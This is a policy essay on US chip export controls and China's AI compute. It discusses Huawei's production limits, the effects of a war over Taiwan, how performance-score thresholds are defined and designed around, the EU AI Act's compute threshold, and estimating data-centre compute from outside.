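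Separating two kinds of export control resolves much of the disagreement. A ban on selling finished chips to China helps Huawei find customers, while restrictions on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit how many chips Huawei can make. The restrictions on machines and memory explain most of Huawei's shortage, and selling H200s to China would not ease it. American policy could therefore allow more chip sales and still limit Huawei's production, though China's labs would get more compute in the meantime.

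The US lead in compute looks safe for this decade but less certain after that. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's present output. Export controls could succeed through 2030 and still leave the United States with a stronger competitor in the 2030s.

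### What a war over Taiwan would change

Nearly all of the American lead comes from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. For years many people thought those factories protected the island, because China needed them as much as anyone did. Lawfare describes how export controls could weaken this "silicon shield". If China can't buy the best Taiwanese chips, it loses less by stopping their production.

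*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong post, predicts that a war would destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry whoever won. China would probably struggle to rebuild it because so much depends on the knowledge of TSMC's engineers. The main effect would be the loss of Taiwanese production for everyone, though China's own factories would probably be less affected.

China would not catch up quickly even then. If it had 2 million H100-equivalents and the United States had seven times as many, the gap would be 12 million. Huawei would take 12 years to close it by making 1 million a year, or one year by making the 12 million a year in the optimistic scenario for 2030. The calculation ignores TSMC's factories in Arizona and chips that wear out, and the gap has widened since 2025. But it shows that a war would help China's relative position in AI much more once its memory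 factories have expanded.

China still has an economic reason to avoid a war over Taiwan, because AI chips are only a small part of what Taiwan makes. Epoch AI traced chips of all kinds through the Chinese and American economies and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a supply disruption as the United States. A war would badly damage China's economy, even if it set back Chinese AI developers less than American ones. Whether that damage would deter China's leaders depends partly on how much they think AI matters. If they came to believe that an American lead would soon be decisive, they would have more reason to accept the damage. The United States would have more reason to defend Taiwan for as long as the American AI industry depends on the island.

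### Why varied chips are harder to regulate

Export rules have to say which chips they cover. The American rules use a score called total processing performance:

**score = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits**

Exporting a chip to China requires a licence if the chip scores 4,800 or more. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,832 (1,979 × 8). At first the rule applied only if the chip could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and the government dropped the data-speed condition in October 2023.

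Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores 2,368, about half the limit. But its memory delivers 4 TB per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed matters most when a chip serves one user at a time. The H20 could read a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits 57 times per second, compared with 48 for the H100. The H20's score is 15% of the H100's, yet it would write answers for a single user about 19% faster. The H100 would still be far better for training and for large batches.

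When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed. That closes one gap, but memory speed is a poor measure for other designs. A chip that keeps the model in memory on the processor may have no external memory to measure. A chip with the model wired into its circuits doesn't have to read the parameters from memory at all. Each new kind of chip could need its own limit, and designers can aim just below each limit.

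The choice of measure also affects how strong a rival looks. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chip production in 2028, using only Chinese HBM, to equal about 1% of Nvidia's in arithmetic capacity and 3.2% in memory bandwidth.

Rules about models have a similar problem. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model trained with that much compute using about a ninth as much, well below the threshold. The rule also doesn't count compute used after training. A custom chip that made inference ten times cheaper would let a model below the threshold reason ten times as long on the same budget.

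Inspectors may also misjudge a data centre's compute from outside. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's compute from satellite images of its cooling equipment and evidence about which chips it uses. By that estimate, its 170 megawatts run the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. With the mix of Nvidia chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, the same power would run the equivalent of about 160,000. An observer who guessed the wrong chip could therefore misjudge the compute by a factor of two, and unfamiliar custom designs would make the guess harder.

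A regulator could instead test how fast each chip does useful work, as Epoch AI tries to do with its new inference index. But test results depend on the workload and improve as engineers write better software, so a chip might pass the test when its maker exports it and exceed the limit a year later. The peak speed on a specification sheet is a cruder measure, but it stays the same after the sale. The November rule on remote access avoids some of these difficulties because it requires data centres to identify their customers, whatever the design of the chip.
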